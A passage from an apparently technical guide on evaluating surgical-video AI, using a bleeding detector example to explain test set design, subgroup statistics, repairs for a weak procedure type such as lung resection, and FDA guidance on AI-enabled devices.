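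The test set may need many more recordings than operations with bleeds, because some operations contain no bleed that fits the definition. If one lung resection in four contains such bleeds, 36 operations with bleeds require about 144 recordings. By comparison, the median test set in the conference papers that Reinke and colleagues examined had 22 videos. In this example, one procedure type alone would need at least 22 operations with bleeds.

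### Which video to include

The evaluator sets a target number of recordings for each procedure type and collects until every type reaches its target. A large total does not guarantee this. The Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons gathered 1,000 videos from 54 institutions for its Critical View of Safety Challenge, which is about whether the surgeon has clearly exposed the right structures before cutting. Every video shows a gallbladder removal, so the collection can show how a model performs at different hospitals but not how it performs on lung surgery. Gallbladder removal also dominates the studies reviewed by King and colleagues and by Carstens and colleagues. In the Carstens review, 59% of studies included it, and 71% used data from a single institution.

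Within each procedure type, consecutive recordings are better than hand-picked ones, because people tend to pick clear recordings. If spurting bleeds are too rare to appear in a consecutive series, the evaluator can add some but should report them separately. The set should also include recordings without any bleeds. They don't affect the detection rate, but without them the false alarm rate would cover only operations with bleeding.

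The test set has to include poor-quality video. Suppose 10 of the 50 lung bleeds happened in heavy smoke and the detector missed all 10. Discarding the smoky video would raise its detection rate from 40% (20 of 50) to 50% (20 of 40) without any change in the detector. If one type of surgery produces more smoke than another, discarding smoky video also hides part of the gap between them.

The evaluator may still need to exclude some video, such as corrupted files or views outside the body, but should write the rules in advance and publish the number of exclusions for each procedure type. Carstens and colleagues found that 72% of studies did not discuss data selection, and only 11% described their exclusions in detail.

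### Labelling and locking the set

Two surgeons should label each recording separately, with a third to settle disagreements. All three should work without seeing the detector's output, like the people who tag the subgroups.

This rule conflicts with a common time-saving method, in which a model drafts the labels and people correct them. Liu, Wang and colleagues used this method in *SurgSLOT* to build iSurg, a collection of surgical videos with outlines of instruments and tissue. One annotator's speed rose from 3 outlines a minute to 26. For four hysterectomy videos in the test set, people marked the targets on selected frames, and a version of SAM2, a general model for outlining objects, drafted the rest. Annotators corrected every draft and a senior surgeon approved it. Several models the team compared on these videos are also based on SAM2, so any drafting errors the reviewers missed could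 favour those models.

Draft annotations are riskier for bleeding because reviewers can easily see a badly drawn outline, but they have no mark to correct when the draft misses a bleed. If the detector supplies the drafts, the bleeds it misses may never be counted, which would make its detection rate look too high.

Once the labels are complete, the evaluator locks the test set by freezing the video, the labels, the list of subgroups, the confidence threshold and the scoring code, then logs every use. The developer chooses the threshold using separate video. Locking matters because repeated testing gives a weak detector more chances to pass by luck. A detector with a true detection rate of 85% has about a 1.5% chance of finding 57 or more of 60 independent bleeds. If a team tests ten such versions and keeps the best, the chance that at least one reaches 57 rises to about 14%, assuming the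 ten results are independent. The real chance would be lower, though still above 1.5%, because versions of one detector tend to miss the same bleeds.

Reinke and colleagues found that 37% of papers from a leading conference in 2023, and 74% from the same conference in 2025, didn't make clear whether the authors had kept their test set untouched. Two readers screened each of the 2023 papers but only one screened the 2025 papers, so some of the increase may come from the change in screening. If an evaluator later finds that training patients have leaked into the test set, Reinke and colleagues advise treating the set as compromised and using a new one for any final claim.

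### Balanced folds with pooled results

A team can spread operation types evenly across its test sets without publishing a result for any one type. *Ensuring privacy protection in the era of big laparoscopic video data* (Schulze, Tran and colleagues, 2023) describes IODA, an algorithm that finds frames filmed outside the patient's body, developed with 100 videos of 23 operation types. For five-fold cross-validation, the team sorted the videos by hand into five sets of 20 with a similar total length and mix of operations. This made the five rounds of testing comparable and gave the model a broad mix to train on in each round, but the paper reports no results by operation type.

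The main results, however, pool all the operations. IODA correctly identified 96.6% of the frames filmed outside the body and 99.2% of those filmed inside. The paper breaks the results down by type of frame, such as views through the tube that holds the camera, but not by type of operation.

These pooled figures are calculated over frames, so longer operations have more influence on them. The two oesophagus removals averaged 515 minutes, while the 19 gallbladder removals averaged 55. Each group supplied about 17 hours of video, so the two oesophagus patients influenced the figures roughly as much as the 19 gallbladder patients.

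IODA also made an error that may be specific to one type of procedure. In a kidney removal in which the surgeon put a hand into the abdomen, it misclassified the glove as a view outside the body. The pooled score doesn't show how often this happened or how much usable video would be lost in operations of that kind.

Schulze and colleagues could have made a table of results by operation without running the model again, because cross-validation tests every video once. Some rows would have been based on a single video, since the collection had only one sleeve gastrectomy and one left hemicolectomy. The team could have grouped those operations with similar ones and printed the number of videos beside each result.

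### Leaving a whole procedure type out of training

A separate test measures how well a detector performs when a hospital uses it on a procedure missing from its training data. The developer trains a version without any video of one procedure type, then tests it on that type. In the 2019 instrument competition that Reinke and colleagues reanalysed, competitors trained their models on two kinds of bowel operation, rectal resection and removal of the colon and rectum, and the final stage tested the models on sigmoid resection.

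The iSurg collection applies the same idea to a less closely related operation. It combines 16 data sets from six procedure types, and kidney removal appears only in the test data. Every other test set also comes from a source absent from training, but its procedure type does appear in training. The table gives one SurgSLOT model's scores for outlining instruments. Each score is the average of IoU and a measure of how closely the outline follows the instrument's true edge.

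| Test set | Procedure type in training? | Videos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostatectomy | Yes | 10 | 75.8 |
| Hysterectomy, public set | Yes | 6 | 90.3 |
| Hysterectomy, Singapore hospital | Yes | 4 | 87.6 |
| Kidney removal, 2017 set | No | 3 | 86.6 |
| Kidney removal, 2018 set | No | 4 | 85.3 |

The scores for kidney removal are within the range of the others, so leaving it out of training did no obvious harm. But the test sets differ in length, instruments and difficulty, and the model might have scored even higher on kidney removal if its training had included it.

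A better comparison keeps the test video the same and changes the training. Liu and colleagues trained one version of SAM2 on kidney removal and another on the other iSurg procedures, then tested both on kidney removal. The version without kidney training scored higher on outlining instruments (82.0 against 75.9 on the 2017 set and 79.9 against 76.7 on the 2018 set) but lower on tissue (66.7 against 74.4). This may be because instruments look similar across operations, while a kidney does not resemble the organs in the other videos. The amount of training data also differed, because the iSurg training set is far larger than the kidney sets.

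These models also have an advantage over an unaided detector, because a person clicks on the target three times when it first appears and the model then follows it. The scores measure how well the model tracks a known target and do not show whether it would have found the target alone.

The developer of the example detector could train one version with lung video and another with an equal amount of extra abdominal video instead, then test both on the locked lung recordings. The difference between their scores would show how much training on lung video helps. The version without lung video is not the one on sale, so its score can't replace the product's own lung result.

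### Comparing procedure types

The table below gives the running detector's original results in a form that readers can check. All the calculations assume five bleeds per operation and a design effect of 1.8.

| Procedure type | Operations | Bleeds found | Detection rate (95% interval) | Hours of video | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallbladder removal | 160 | 760 of 800 | 95% (93 to 97) | 160 | 0.5 |
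| Colorectal resection | 30 | 138 of 150 | 92% (84 to 96) | 90 | 0.4 |
| Lung resection | 10 | 20 of 50 | 40% (24 to 58) | 30 | 0.1 |

The detector's measured detection rate on colorectal resection is 92%, but the lower end of the confidence interval falls just below the 85% floor. More test video of this surgery is needed to tell whether the detector is good enough.

To compare two procedure types, the evaluator calculates an interval for the difference between their rates. Checking whether the two separate intervals overlap is less reliable, because they can overlap slightly even when the difference is clear. Newcombe's method builds the new interval from the Wilson limits. If p₁ and p₂ are the higher and lower rates, l₁ is the lower limit for p₁ and u₂ is the upper limit for p₂, then

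**lower limit of the difference = (p₁ − p₂) − √((p₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − p₂)²)**

The upper limit adds a similar square root, using the upper limit for p₁ and the lower limit for p₂. The difference between gallbladder removal and lung resection is 55 points, with an interval from 37 to 71. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large. The difference between gallbladder removal and colorectal resection is 3 points, with an interval from −2 to 11. The two rates could be equal, but the detector could also be 11 points worse on colorectal resection, so the evaluator should not report that there is no gap.

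Results by subgroup are still uncommon. Reinke and colleagues found that only 28% of the 2023 conference papers broke down their results by any relevant property, such as object size or image quality. They recommend always reporting results for the worst-performing subgroup that matters clinically.

### False findings when there are many comparisons

The more subgroups an evaluator compares, the more likely one is to look bad by chance. Comparing two groups for each of six properties, such as camera and surgeon experience, within three procedure types makes 18 comparisons. If no real differences existed and each comparison had an independent 5% chance of a false finding, the chance of at least one false finding would be 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or about 60%.

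Holm's method keeps that overall chance at 5% or less. Each comparison has a p-value, which is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real one. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. The smallest has to be below 0.05/18, or 0.0028, the next below 0.05/17, and so on. At the first p-value that fails, the evaluator stops and treats that gap and all the remaining ones as unproven. The method also makes real gaps harder to confirm, so an unproven gap with serious consequences deserves a follow-up test on new video.

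The acceptance floor needs no such correction if every procedure type has to pass separately, because a good result in gallbladder removal can't make up for a bad one in lung resection. But a good detector may still fail on at least one type by chance. A detector with a true detection rate of 95% in every type would pass all three about 27% of the time with 60 independent bleeds per type, and about 82% of the time with 100. An evaluator testing many procedure types therefore needs more bleeds from each.

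### Estimates for very small subgroups

Some subgroups will remain too small for a useful result of their own. Partial pooling improves such estimates by moving each one towards the average of similar subgroups. A simple version is

**adjusted rate = (n × own rate + k × group rate) / (n + k)**

where n is the number of events in the subgroup. A statistical model estimates k from how much the subgroups differ beyond what chance would produce, and k is large when they are much alike.

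The detector found five (17%) of the 30 lobectomy bleeds, which included six from each of the five lobes of the lungs. Suppose it found three in one lobe, one in each of two others and none in the last two. If k is 12, the estimated detection rate falls from 50% to 28% for the lobe with three and rises from 0% to 11% for the lobes with none. These estimates are more believable than 50% and 0%, which are each based on only six bleeds.

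The method can also hide a dangerous gap. Suppose the detector found two of six bleeds in hernia repair, or 33%, and the evaluator pools this result with gallbladder and colorectal surgery, where the combined rate is 94.5%. With the same k, the adjusted rate for hernia repair is 74%, and most of that figure comes from the other operations. Partial pooling is reasonable among subgroups that surgeons expect to behave alike, such as the lobes. The evaluator should report the raw counts beside the adjusted rates and never use an adjusted rate to show that a subgroup meets the floor.

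### False alarms and difficult cases

The false alarm column shows only three false alarms in 30 hours of lung resection, so the alert threshold may be too high for that procedure, which would help explain the low detection rate. Three events are too few to estimate the rate precisely. Even if the alarms are independent, the 95% interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.29 per hour. With no false alarms in 30 hours, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1 per hour, because the upper limit after zero events is roughly three divided by the hours observed.

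Printing the counts also lets readers catch mislabelled measures. The abstract of the IODA paper gives a "false positive rate" of 0.99, which would mean that the algorithm was wrong about nearly every frame inside the body. By the paper's counts, it was wrong about 5,052 of 616,113 such frames, or less than 1%. The 0.99 is the specificity, the share of inside frames that it correctly classified as inside.

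A low score in one procedure can also reflect harder cases. In *AnesTRACE*, Huang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested language models on decisions that anaesthetists make during surgery. One model scored 77.4 out of 100 in gastrointestinal cases and 50.0 in plastic and reconstructive cases. Huang and colleagues warn against using such gaps to rank types of surgery by difficulty, because the groups differed in size, case complexity and mix of clinical events. Those differences also make it unsafe to blame the whole gap on the model, and the same caution applies to video detectors.

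An evaluator can estimate how much the mix of cases matters by applying one procedure's mix to another. Suppose the running detector's results divide by type of bleed as follows:

| Type of bleed | Gallbladder removal | Lung resection |
|---|---|---|
| Slow ooze | 136 of 160 (85%) | 9 of 35 (26%) |
| Faster bleeding | 624 of 640 (98%) | 11 of 15 (73%) |
| All bleeds | 760 of 800 (95%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |

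Slow oozes make up 20% of the gallbladder bleeds but 70% of the lung bleeds, and they are harder to detect in both procedures. If lung surgery had the gallbladder mix, its detection rate would be 0.20 × 26% + 0.80 × 73%, or about 64%. The gap would shrink from 55 points to 31, so the mix of bleeds accounts for about 24 points. This estimate is rough because it depends heavily on 15 faster bleeds in lung surgery.

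The adjusted 64% helps the developer look for the cause of the remaining gap. It should not count towards the acceptance floor, because surgeons will use the detector on the bleeds that actually occur in lung surgery, and it finds 40% of those.

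## What to do when one procedure type falls short

The bleeding detector in the running example misses 30 of 50 lung bleeds, so a hospital should switch it off for lung resection while the developer works on a repair. The developer can change the model by adding training video, reweighting the training or starting from a better pretrained model. It can instead change how hospitals use the model, by setting a separate threshold for lung surgery, letting the detector withhold an answer, or permanently excluding lung surgery. These changes in use cost much less than retraining, but they can't teach the model to detect anything new.

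### More labelled video of the weak procedure

How much new video the developer needs depends on the task. Maier (2026), in *Where More Labels Stop Helping*, describes tests of SURGE, a model that Florian Stilz and colleagues pretrained on over 30 million unlabelled frames from 132 procedures. They froze the model, trained a simple linear classifier on its output, and varied the number of labelled videos. With one labelled prostate removal, the larger version of SURGE outlined the scene with a mean IoU of 76.7%, and using eight videos barely changed that. Phase recognition in gastric bypass also levelled off after one video, at an F1 score of 74.0%. Naming complete actions (the instrument, what it does and to which tissue) needed more labelled videos. In prostate surgery, the mAP for this task started at 20.3 and took 14 videos to reach about 38.

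A linear classifier has little capacity to learn, so it might level off where a full detector would keep improving. Stilz's team checked this by retraining more of the model, which raised the scores but did not change the shape of the curves. Even so, a score can level off below the acceptance floor.

Adding labels improved performance more slowly when the timing of events mattered. Xiang and Heiselman trained their monitoring system on gallbladder removals from public data sets, then tested it on gallbladder removals from three German hospitals, where its event F1 was 0.239. They then used 21 local operations to retrain only the part that recognises instruments and phases, which raised the score to 0.470. Because the system had already been trained on this type of operation, the gain doesn't show how much video a new procedure type needs. Some of the gain may also come from learning the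 local labelling rules. The German annotators counted an instrument as present as soon as its tip appeared, which shifted the start times.

In a smaller experiment, they froze most of the recognition model and trained the rest on a few labelled videos. The event F1 scores below are for a slightly simpler version of the system.

| Labelled videos for training | Gallbladder removal, new hospitals | Pituitary surgery |
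|---|---|---|
| None | 0.235 | Not tested |
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.118 |
| 3 | 0.269 | 0.212 |
| 5 | 0.303 | 0.253 |
| 10 | 0.327 | 0.304 |
| All (21 and 15), more of the model retrained | 0.449 | 0.372 |

Training on one local video gave worse results than training on none, perhaps because the model learned the peculiarities of one patient. The last row changes both the training method and the number of videos, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the extra videos.

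A bleeding alarm is more like these timed events than like outlining, so the developer should plan to use tens of lung operations. The developer can train the detector on 5, 10 and 20 of them and check whether the detection rate is still rising on lung patients not used in training.

The choice of video matters too. Skobelev, Fithian and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study in Surgical AI*, trained a model to name 31 instruments in operations at the base of the skull. It never detected one of them, the suction microdebrider, which appeared 497 times in the validation video but only 94 times in the training video. More hours of video without that instrument would have helped little. In the running example, the developer should collect video of lobectomies first, since the detector finds only 17% of the bleeds in them.

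The main demand is on surgeons' time. If one in four lung resections contains a bleed and each operation lasts three hours, finding 20 operations with bleeds requires about 80 recordings, or 240 hours of video. Two surgeons who each watch all of it at normal speed would spend a combined 480 hours.

### More weight for the weak procedure in training

Reweighting needs no new video. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, in which each procedure type counts in proportion to its share of the frames. Balanced sampling instead draws equally often from each type. With G procedure types, training then minimises

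**balanced loss = (L₁ + L₂ + … + L_G) / G**

where L is the average loss within one type. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss of whichever type is doing worst:

**worst-group loss = max(L₁, L₂, …, L_G)**

The algorithm gives each procedure type a weight q and trains on the weighted sum of the losses. After each step, it multiplies each q by e^(η × L), where L is that type's loss, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. The developer chooses η, which sets how quickly weight moves towards the types with high losses.

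In the earlier example, lung resection supplied 2% of the frames with a loss of 1.00, and gallbladder removal supplied the rest with a loss of 0.20. Halving the lung loss lowered the ordinary average by only 0.010. With balanced sampling, halving the lung loss lowers the average by 0.25, while trimming the gallbladder loss by 5% lowers it by only 0.005. Under group DRO with equal starting weights and η = 1, the lung weight rises from 50% to 69% after one step and keeps rising as long as the lung loss is higher than the gallbladder loss.

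Both methods can fail when the network memorises its training video. Balanced sampling in this example shows the model each lung frame 49 times as often as each gallbladder frame, but the lung frames still come from the same few patients. Once the network fits all the training frames, every training loss is close to zero, so weighting the losses has almost no effect. In one experiment by Skobelev and colleagues, a model labelled 98.6% of its training frames exactly right, but only 39.6% of the frames from new operations. Stopping the training early, or adding a penalty for fitting fine detail, can delay memorisation. The developer should decide when to stop by measuring performance on the worst procedure type in separate patients.

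Group DRO can also backfire when training can't reduce a group's loss. If the lung labels are inconsistent, or many lung bleeds are invisible on video, the algorithm keeps moving weight to lung surgery and may make the detector worse on other procedures. Reweighting is most promising when the detector does badly even on the lung video it trained on. If it does well on that video but badly on new patients, the developer needs training video from more lung patients.

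### Starting from a model pretrained on many procedures

Pretraining lets a model learn what surgery looks like from unlabelled video before it learns a particular task. In *A generalizable foundation model for intraoperative understanding across surgical procedures*, Park, Jeon and colleagues (2026) used 4.3 million frames from more than 21 procedures to build a model called ZEN. They first trained another model on the frames without labels, then trained ZEN to reproduce the internal outputs of that model and of PeskaVLP, an earlier model trained on surgical video paired with text.

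With the pretrained part frozen, ZEN averaged 0.579 across 15 tasks, compared with 0.536 for the next best surgical model. That average mixes F1, Dice, text similarity and other measures, so the gap is not a difference in detection rate. The gains were also uneven. When the team retrained the whole model to judge the critical view of safety, ZEN scored 0.386 and PeskaVLP 0.382, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

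In *Large-scale self-supervised video foundation model for intelligent surgery*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues argue for "procedure-agnostic" methods because there are thousands of surgical procedures and labelling enough video of each would cost too much. Their model, SurgVISTA, learned by filling in hidden parts of video from more than 20 procedures. Hysterectomy made up 1.13% of that video, yet SurgVISTA recognised its phases 4.7% more accurately than the best model pretrained on everyday images or video. It also beat the comparison models on cataract surgery, which was not in its pretraining video.

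These results are encouraging for rare procedures, but the hysterectomy and cataract tests measure phase recognition, and the developers still trained each model on labelled video of the target procedure. Pretraining therefore reduces the need for labels but doesn't remove it. On some tasks, the model in *LEMON* (2025) did better with half the labelled data than other surgical models did with all of it. Xiang and Heiselman found a similar benefit with five labelled pituitary operations, where an image model already adapted to gallbladder removal scored 0.29 and a general-purpose one scored 0.19.

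A large general-purpose model with no surgical training is a much weaker option for an unfamiliar operation. Skobelev and colleagues, at the University of Chicago and a surgical data charity, tested 19 open-weight vision-language models on skull base surgery. They counted a frame as correct only if the model named every visible instrument and no others. Always giving the most common set of instruments scored 13.4%. Only the largest model beat that, with 14.5%. The team then repeated some of the tests on gallbladder removal.

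| Model | Skull base surgery, 31 instruments | Gallbladder removal, 6 instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most common set | 13.4% | 34.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B, untrained on the task | 9.8% | 6.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, untrained on the task | Not tested | 69.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B, trained on the task | 51.1% | 83.0% |
| YOLOv12-m, trained on the task | 54.7% | 81.4% |

YOLOv12-m, a specialised detector, outperformed Gemma in skull base surgery despite being about a thousandth of its size. Richer training labels could explain the lead, because they included boxes drawn around the instruments, whereas Gemma had only lists of instrument names. Another small network, trained on the same lists as Gemma, scored 39.6%. The result still shows that a developer can match a very large model on this task with a small one, which is also cheaper to run in an operating room.

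Among newer models, Gemini 3 Flash came within 14 points of the trained models in gallbladder removal without any training on the task. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 52.4%, and GPT-5.4 scored 32.1%, which is lower than always giving the most common answer would score. The gallbladder videos are public, so some of these models may have seen them in training. The skull base videos are private and the team could not send them to outside companies, so there is no such comparison for that less familiar operation.

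In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, 16 of the 17 models did better at listing instruments than a baseline that always gives the most common answer, though none scored well. Letting models search surgical references and use a tool that outlines objects improved instrument recognition in 15 of 16 models on a set of difficult cases, but did not reliably improve judgements of safety or skill. *SurgEye* (2026) reports that untrained models were still close to chance on one of its four kinds of question. Neither the Chicago team nor Zhang's tested the strongest general models available in late 2026. Running a current one on the lung validation video takes little work, so this would be worth doing before ruling the model out.

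### A separate threshold for each procedure

In the running example, lowering the threshold raised bleed detection in lung surgery from 40% to 88% with an acceptable false alarm rate, because the detector already separated bleeds from background well.

Another detector might separate them much less well. Suppose it also finds 40% of lung bleeds but raises one false alarm per hour, and that lowering the threshold raises these figures to 70% and six per hour. The table shows the results at both thresholds for eight three-hour lung resections, two of which contain five bleeds each.

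| | Usual threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 40% | 70% |
| False alarms per hour | 1 | 6 |
| Bleeds found, out of 10 | 4 | 7 |
| False alarms in 24 hours | 24 | 144 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 14% | 5% |

The lower threshold finds three more bleeds but adds 120 false alarms, or 40 for each extra bleed. The detector needs retraining, because it still falls short of the 85% acceptance floor and now also exceeds the limit of one false alarm per hour. The team would hear an average of 18 false alarms per operation and might begin to ignore the alerts, in which case the 70% detection rate would overstate the benefit.

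Xiang and Heiselman tested new thresholds in pituitary surgery. They first retrained the recognition part of the system on 15 pituitary operations. With the thresholds from gallbladder removal, the retrained system had an event F1 of 0.372. Resetting the thresholds on three other pituitary operations raised it to 0.397, the same score as a version whose alert logic had been trained on pituitary surgery. The gain is small but required only three labelled operations. The developer of a bleeding detector would need more, because three operations might contain hardly any bleeds.

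If each procedure type has its own threshold, the software needs to know which operation is under way. A wrong setting could bring back the low detection rate or cause too many alarms during a gallbladder removal.

### Withholding an answer when unsure

Some detectors can decline to answer. *When accuracy hides risk* (Xiang, Yu and Xu, 2026) studies this option for the critical view of safety in gallbladder removal. Just before the surgeon applies the first clip, the system either confirms that the view is sufficient or prompts the surgeon to verify it. Three experts rated each video, and the majority decided whether each criterion was met. The most important subgroup is the "disputed" videos, which were insufficient by this standard although one expert had accepted them.

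The threshold is usually set so that, on average, at most 10% of all insufficient videos are wrongly confirmed. In the 300 test videos, this rule wrongly confirmed 25 of the 238 insufficient videos (10.5%), but 8 of the 39 disputed ones (21%). A more accurate model could increase the error on disputed videos. Suppose that 27% of insufficient videos are disputed, as in the study's training set, and that the overall error stays at 10%. If the error on undisputed videos falls from 6% to 3%, the error on disputed ones must rise from 21% to 29%.

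Xiang and colleagues therefore set a limit for each group. For every possible threshold, they counted the errors in each group of calibration videos and calculated

**p = chance of seeing this few errors, or fewer, if the true error rate were 10%**

The chosen threshold was the most permissive one at which p was at most 0.10 for every group, including disputed videos and the videos from each camera manufacturer and country. The new rule wrongly confirmed 2 of the 39 disputed test videos (5%), with an upper confidence limit of 15%. During development, counting errors on disputed videos 5 or 11 times as heavily, instead of giving those videos their own limit, had left their error rate at 16% to 19%.

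The new rule provided this protection but lowered the share of sufficient videos that the system confirmed on time from 35% to 10%. About half of the confirmations were correct under both the old rule (29 of 54) and the new one (8 of 15), so the system made fewer wrong confirmations mainly because it made fewer confirmations overall.

This method can't rescue a procedure with hardly any video. Even with no errors at all, a group needs enough calibration cases n to satisfy

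**(1 − error limit)ⁿ ≤ 0.10**

That means at least 22 cases for a 10% limit, 45 for 5% and 230 for 1%. The calculation is valid only if each case comes from a different patient. When the team left a country or manufacturer out of the calibration, the error on disputed videos from that country or manufacturer stayed at about 5%. This is good evidence for new hospitals, but every video showed gallbladder removal, so we can infer little from it about a new procedure type.

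Withholding works better for a check that a surgeon requests than for a continuous alarm. When a bleeding detector is silent, the team may assume that there is no bleeding, so the screen has to show when the detector has stopped monitoring. The evaluator also has to count bleeds during those periods as missed. Suppose the detector withholds during 25 of 50 lung bleeds and finds 18 of the other 25. Its detection rate is 72% while it is monitoring, but only 36% across all 50 bleeds. The acceptance floor should apply to the 36%, with the 72% reported beside it.

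For lung surgery, withholding the detector's output makes the most sense during short periods of smoke or a dirty lens, when someone can clear the view. If the detector is unsure for most of an operation, excluding the procedure is simpler.

### Excluding the procedure in software

The manufacturer can remove lung resection from the detector's intended use, which takes effect immediately and needs no training video. But a sentence in the manual won't stop a busy team from leaving the detector on. The software should read the procedure code from the operating schedule, ask a team member to confirm it, and start only if the procedure is on an approved list. If the code is missing or unfamiliar, the detector should stay off. While it is off, the screen should show that bleeding detection is unavailable, so that the team doesn't take the lack of alerts to mean there is no bleeding.

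Scheduling errors will still get through. If a hospital performs 200 lung resections a year and 2% have the wrong code, the detector could run in four of them. A second model that identifies the operation from the video could catch some of these errors, but it would also need to be tested on each procedure type. The manufacturer also has to decide what the detector should do when a surgeon changes the plan during an operation or combines two procedures. Testers should try these cases on the installed software, along with missing codes and codes for related operations.

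Excluding lung operations means that lung patients lose whatever help the detector gave. In the running example, it detects 20 of every 50 bleeds, some of which the team might have noticed later without the alarm. Exclusion is still safer if surgeons would watch less carefully because they trusted the alarm. With the necessary permissions, the hospital can keep recording lung operations to collect video for improving the detector later.

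### Matching the repair to the cause

The checks described earlier for finding the cause of a gap should come before any large labelling project.

| Cause of the gap | Try first | Unlikely to help |
|---|---|---|
| Too few lung patients in training | More lung patients and a pretrained model | Reweighting alone |
| Enough lung patients, but too little weight | Balanced sampling or group DRO | A new threshold, if the detector can't tell bleeds from background |
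| Unfamiliar tissue or instruments | Video that shows them | More video without them |
| A shortcut or a learned order of steps | Video in which the cue or the order varies | More video with the same pattern |
| A different hospital or camera | Video from that hospital or camera | Lung video from elsewhere |
| Inconsistent labels | Relabelling, then a new score | Group DRO |
| A threshold that is too high | A separate threshold | A large labelling project |
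| Smoke or a dirty lens for short periods | Withholding with a visible warning | A lower threshold |
| Bleeds that nobody can see on the video | A better camera view, or exclusion | More labels |

When the gap has several causes, a developer might fix the labels first, then retrain with more lung video, and choose the lung threshold last, because retraining changes the confidence values.

### Testing the repaired detector

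The developer can't show that the repair worked by retesting on the old lung test set. They have probably studied its 30 missed bleeds and chosen the new video, weights or threshold with them in mind, so a better result might apply only to those ten patients. The developer can add the old recordings to the training or validation video, but the final test needs new patients. Under the earlier assumptions, a reliable lung test needs 36 operations with bleeds, not counting those used for training.

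Retraining can also make the detector worse at operations it used to handle well. Xiang and Heiselman trained their alert logic on simulated recognition errors, hoping it would work better in new settings. Its score on gallbladder removal fell by 0.035, and its performance elsewhere did not improve.

A small loss on a common procedure can outweigh a large gain on a rare one. Suppose retraining raises the detection rate in lung resection from 40% to 70% but lowers it in gallbladder removal from 95% to 91%. In the original mix of 1,000 bleeds, the new detector finds 15 more lung bleeds and misses 32 more gallbladder bleeds. The rate in lung resection is still below the 85% floor, so the hospital would be better off keeping the old detector for gallbladder removal and using no detector for lung resection.

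The evaluator should therefore retest the detector on every procedure type in the intended use, measuring both detection and false alarms. Running the old and new detectors on the same recordings shows which bleeds only one of them finds. The evaluator can reuse the locked gallbladder and colorectal sets if nobody used them to design the repair, but repeated use would gradually make them less reliable as tests too.

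Using a separate threshold for lung surgery, or excluding lung surgery, leaves the model unchanged, so its output in other procedures should stay the same. The evaluator can check this by running the complete software on stored gallbladder and colorectal video and comparing every alert with the earlier log. Any difference would point to a fault in how the software selects its settings. Regulators may need to review the change before hospitals can use it.

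## What regulators and reporting standards require

The main rules for medical AI in the United States, Europe and the United Kingdom call for manufacturers to consider subgroups, but they describe those subgroups mostly by patient, hospital and equipment. They cover the type of operation mainly as part of the device's intended use. A manufacturer that lists many types of operation in a device's intended use may therefore be able to follow the written advice without publishing a result for each.

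The bleeding detector example shows how a gap can go unnoticed even when that advice is followed. Suppose men and women in the test set had the same mix of operations, five hospitals each supplied that mix, and only the type of operation affected detection. The detection rate would then be about 92% for each sex and at each hospital, and neither breakdown would reveal the 40% rate in lung resection.

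### The FDA's draft guidance on AI-enabled devices

The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) sets out what a manufacturer should submit when it applies to the agency to sell a device that uses AI. The FDA issued this non-binding guidance as a draft in January 2025. In fiscal 2026, the final version was on the agency's B-list, a second tier of priorities. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that finishing it had become a top priority for fiscal 2027, so it was still a draft at the start of October 2026. *Device makers wary of FDA guidance for AI-enabled software functions* (McCarty, 2025) reported that two major trade associations called the draft partly redundant with earlier guidance.

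The FDA's draft says labelling, including the user manual, should explain "device performance across important subgroups". It lists patient characteristics (such as sex, age, race, ethnicity and disease severity), geographic sites and data collection equipment as generally appropriate ways to define those subgroups. The list does not include procedure type. The FDA also wants a confidence interval with every performance estimate and, where applicable, subgroup results for each operating point (a setting such as an alert threshold).

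For validation, the draft recommends a statistical plan that names the subgroup analyses in advance. FDA Law Blog's *AI May Make Your Device More Efficient* (2025) explains that the appropriate subgroups depend on the device's intended use. Under that wording, an FDA reviewer could reasonably ask for results by procedure for a detector sold for both abdominal and lung surgery. But the manufacturer writes the first version of the plan and could leave that analysis out.

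Several other recommendations would help to expose a gap between procedures, even though their authors had patients and scanners in mind:

- Validation data should sufficiently represent the population in the intended use. A test set without any lung resections would be hard to defend if the manufacturer claims lung surgery, although one with 5% might pass.
- Test data should be independent of the training data, for example by coming from completely different hospitals. FDA Law Blog adds that manufacturers should not clean the test data, which argues against discarding smoky video.
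- The FDA warns about confounding, such as photographing all the diseased cases with the same instrument. If the validation data contain the same pattern, the error is particularly hard to find. Lung video that comes from a single hospital creates a similar problem.
- Labelling should describe known limitations, including a training set with only a few patients who had a rare form of a disease. A manufacturer could use the same part of the label to disclose that it trained on few lung resections.
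- If users can change the alert threshold, the manufacturer should explain when to choose each setting and how to see which one is active. This bears directly on a detector with a separate threshold for lung surgery.

The draft also includes a template for a model card, which is a short summary of a model's purpose and performance. It shows an example of a model card inside a public summary of the kind that accompanies many FDA clearances. Model cards are optional, however, so buyers can find good questions to ask in the draft but may not find the answers in the public summary.

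### Changing a detector after authorisation

A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer update an AI device without a new application for each change, if the FDA has already approved the plan. The FDA's final guidance on these plans, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, is dated August 2025. In *Regulating Digital Surgery to Balance Safety and Innovation*, Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues summarise the three parts of a plan: a description of the planned modifications, a protocol with acceptance criteria for testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

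Suppose the example detector is already authorised for lung resection. Its developer could write a plan to retrain it on more lung video and release the new version once it passes the agreed tests. Such a plan can't take a device outside its intended use, so if that use is narrow, the developer would probably need to file a new application to add another kind of operation.

The acceptance criteria matter more than the list of changes. In the earlier retraining example, the detection rate rose from 40% to 70% in lung resection but fell from 95% to 91% in gallbladder removal. The new pooled rate is 901 of 1,000 bleeds, or 90.1%. If the plan required only a pooled rate of at least 90%, the developer could release this version, although it is worse at gallbladder removal, the most common operation, and still far below the 85% floor in lung resection. If the plan set a criterion for each procedure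 type, the developer could not release it.

### International, European and UK rules

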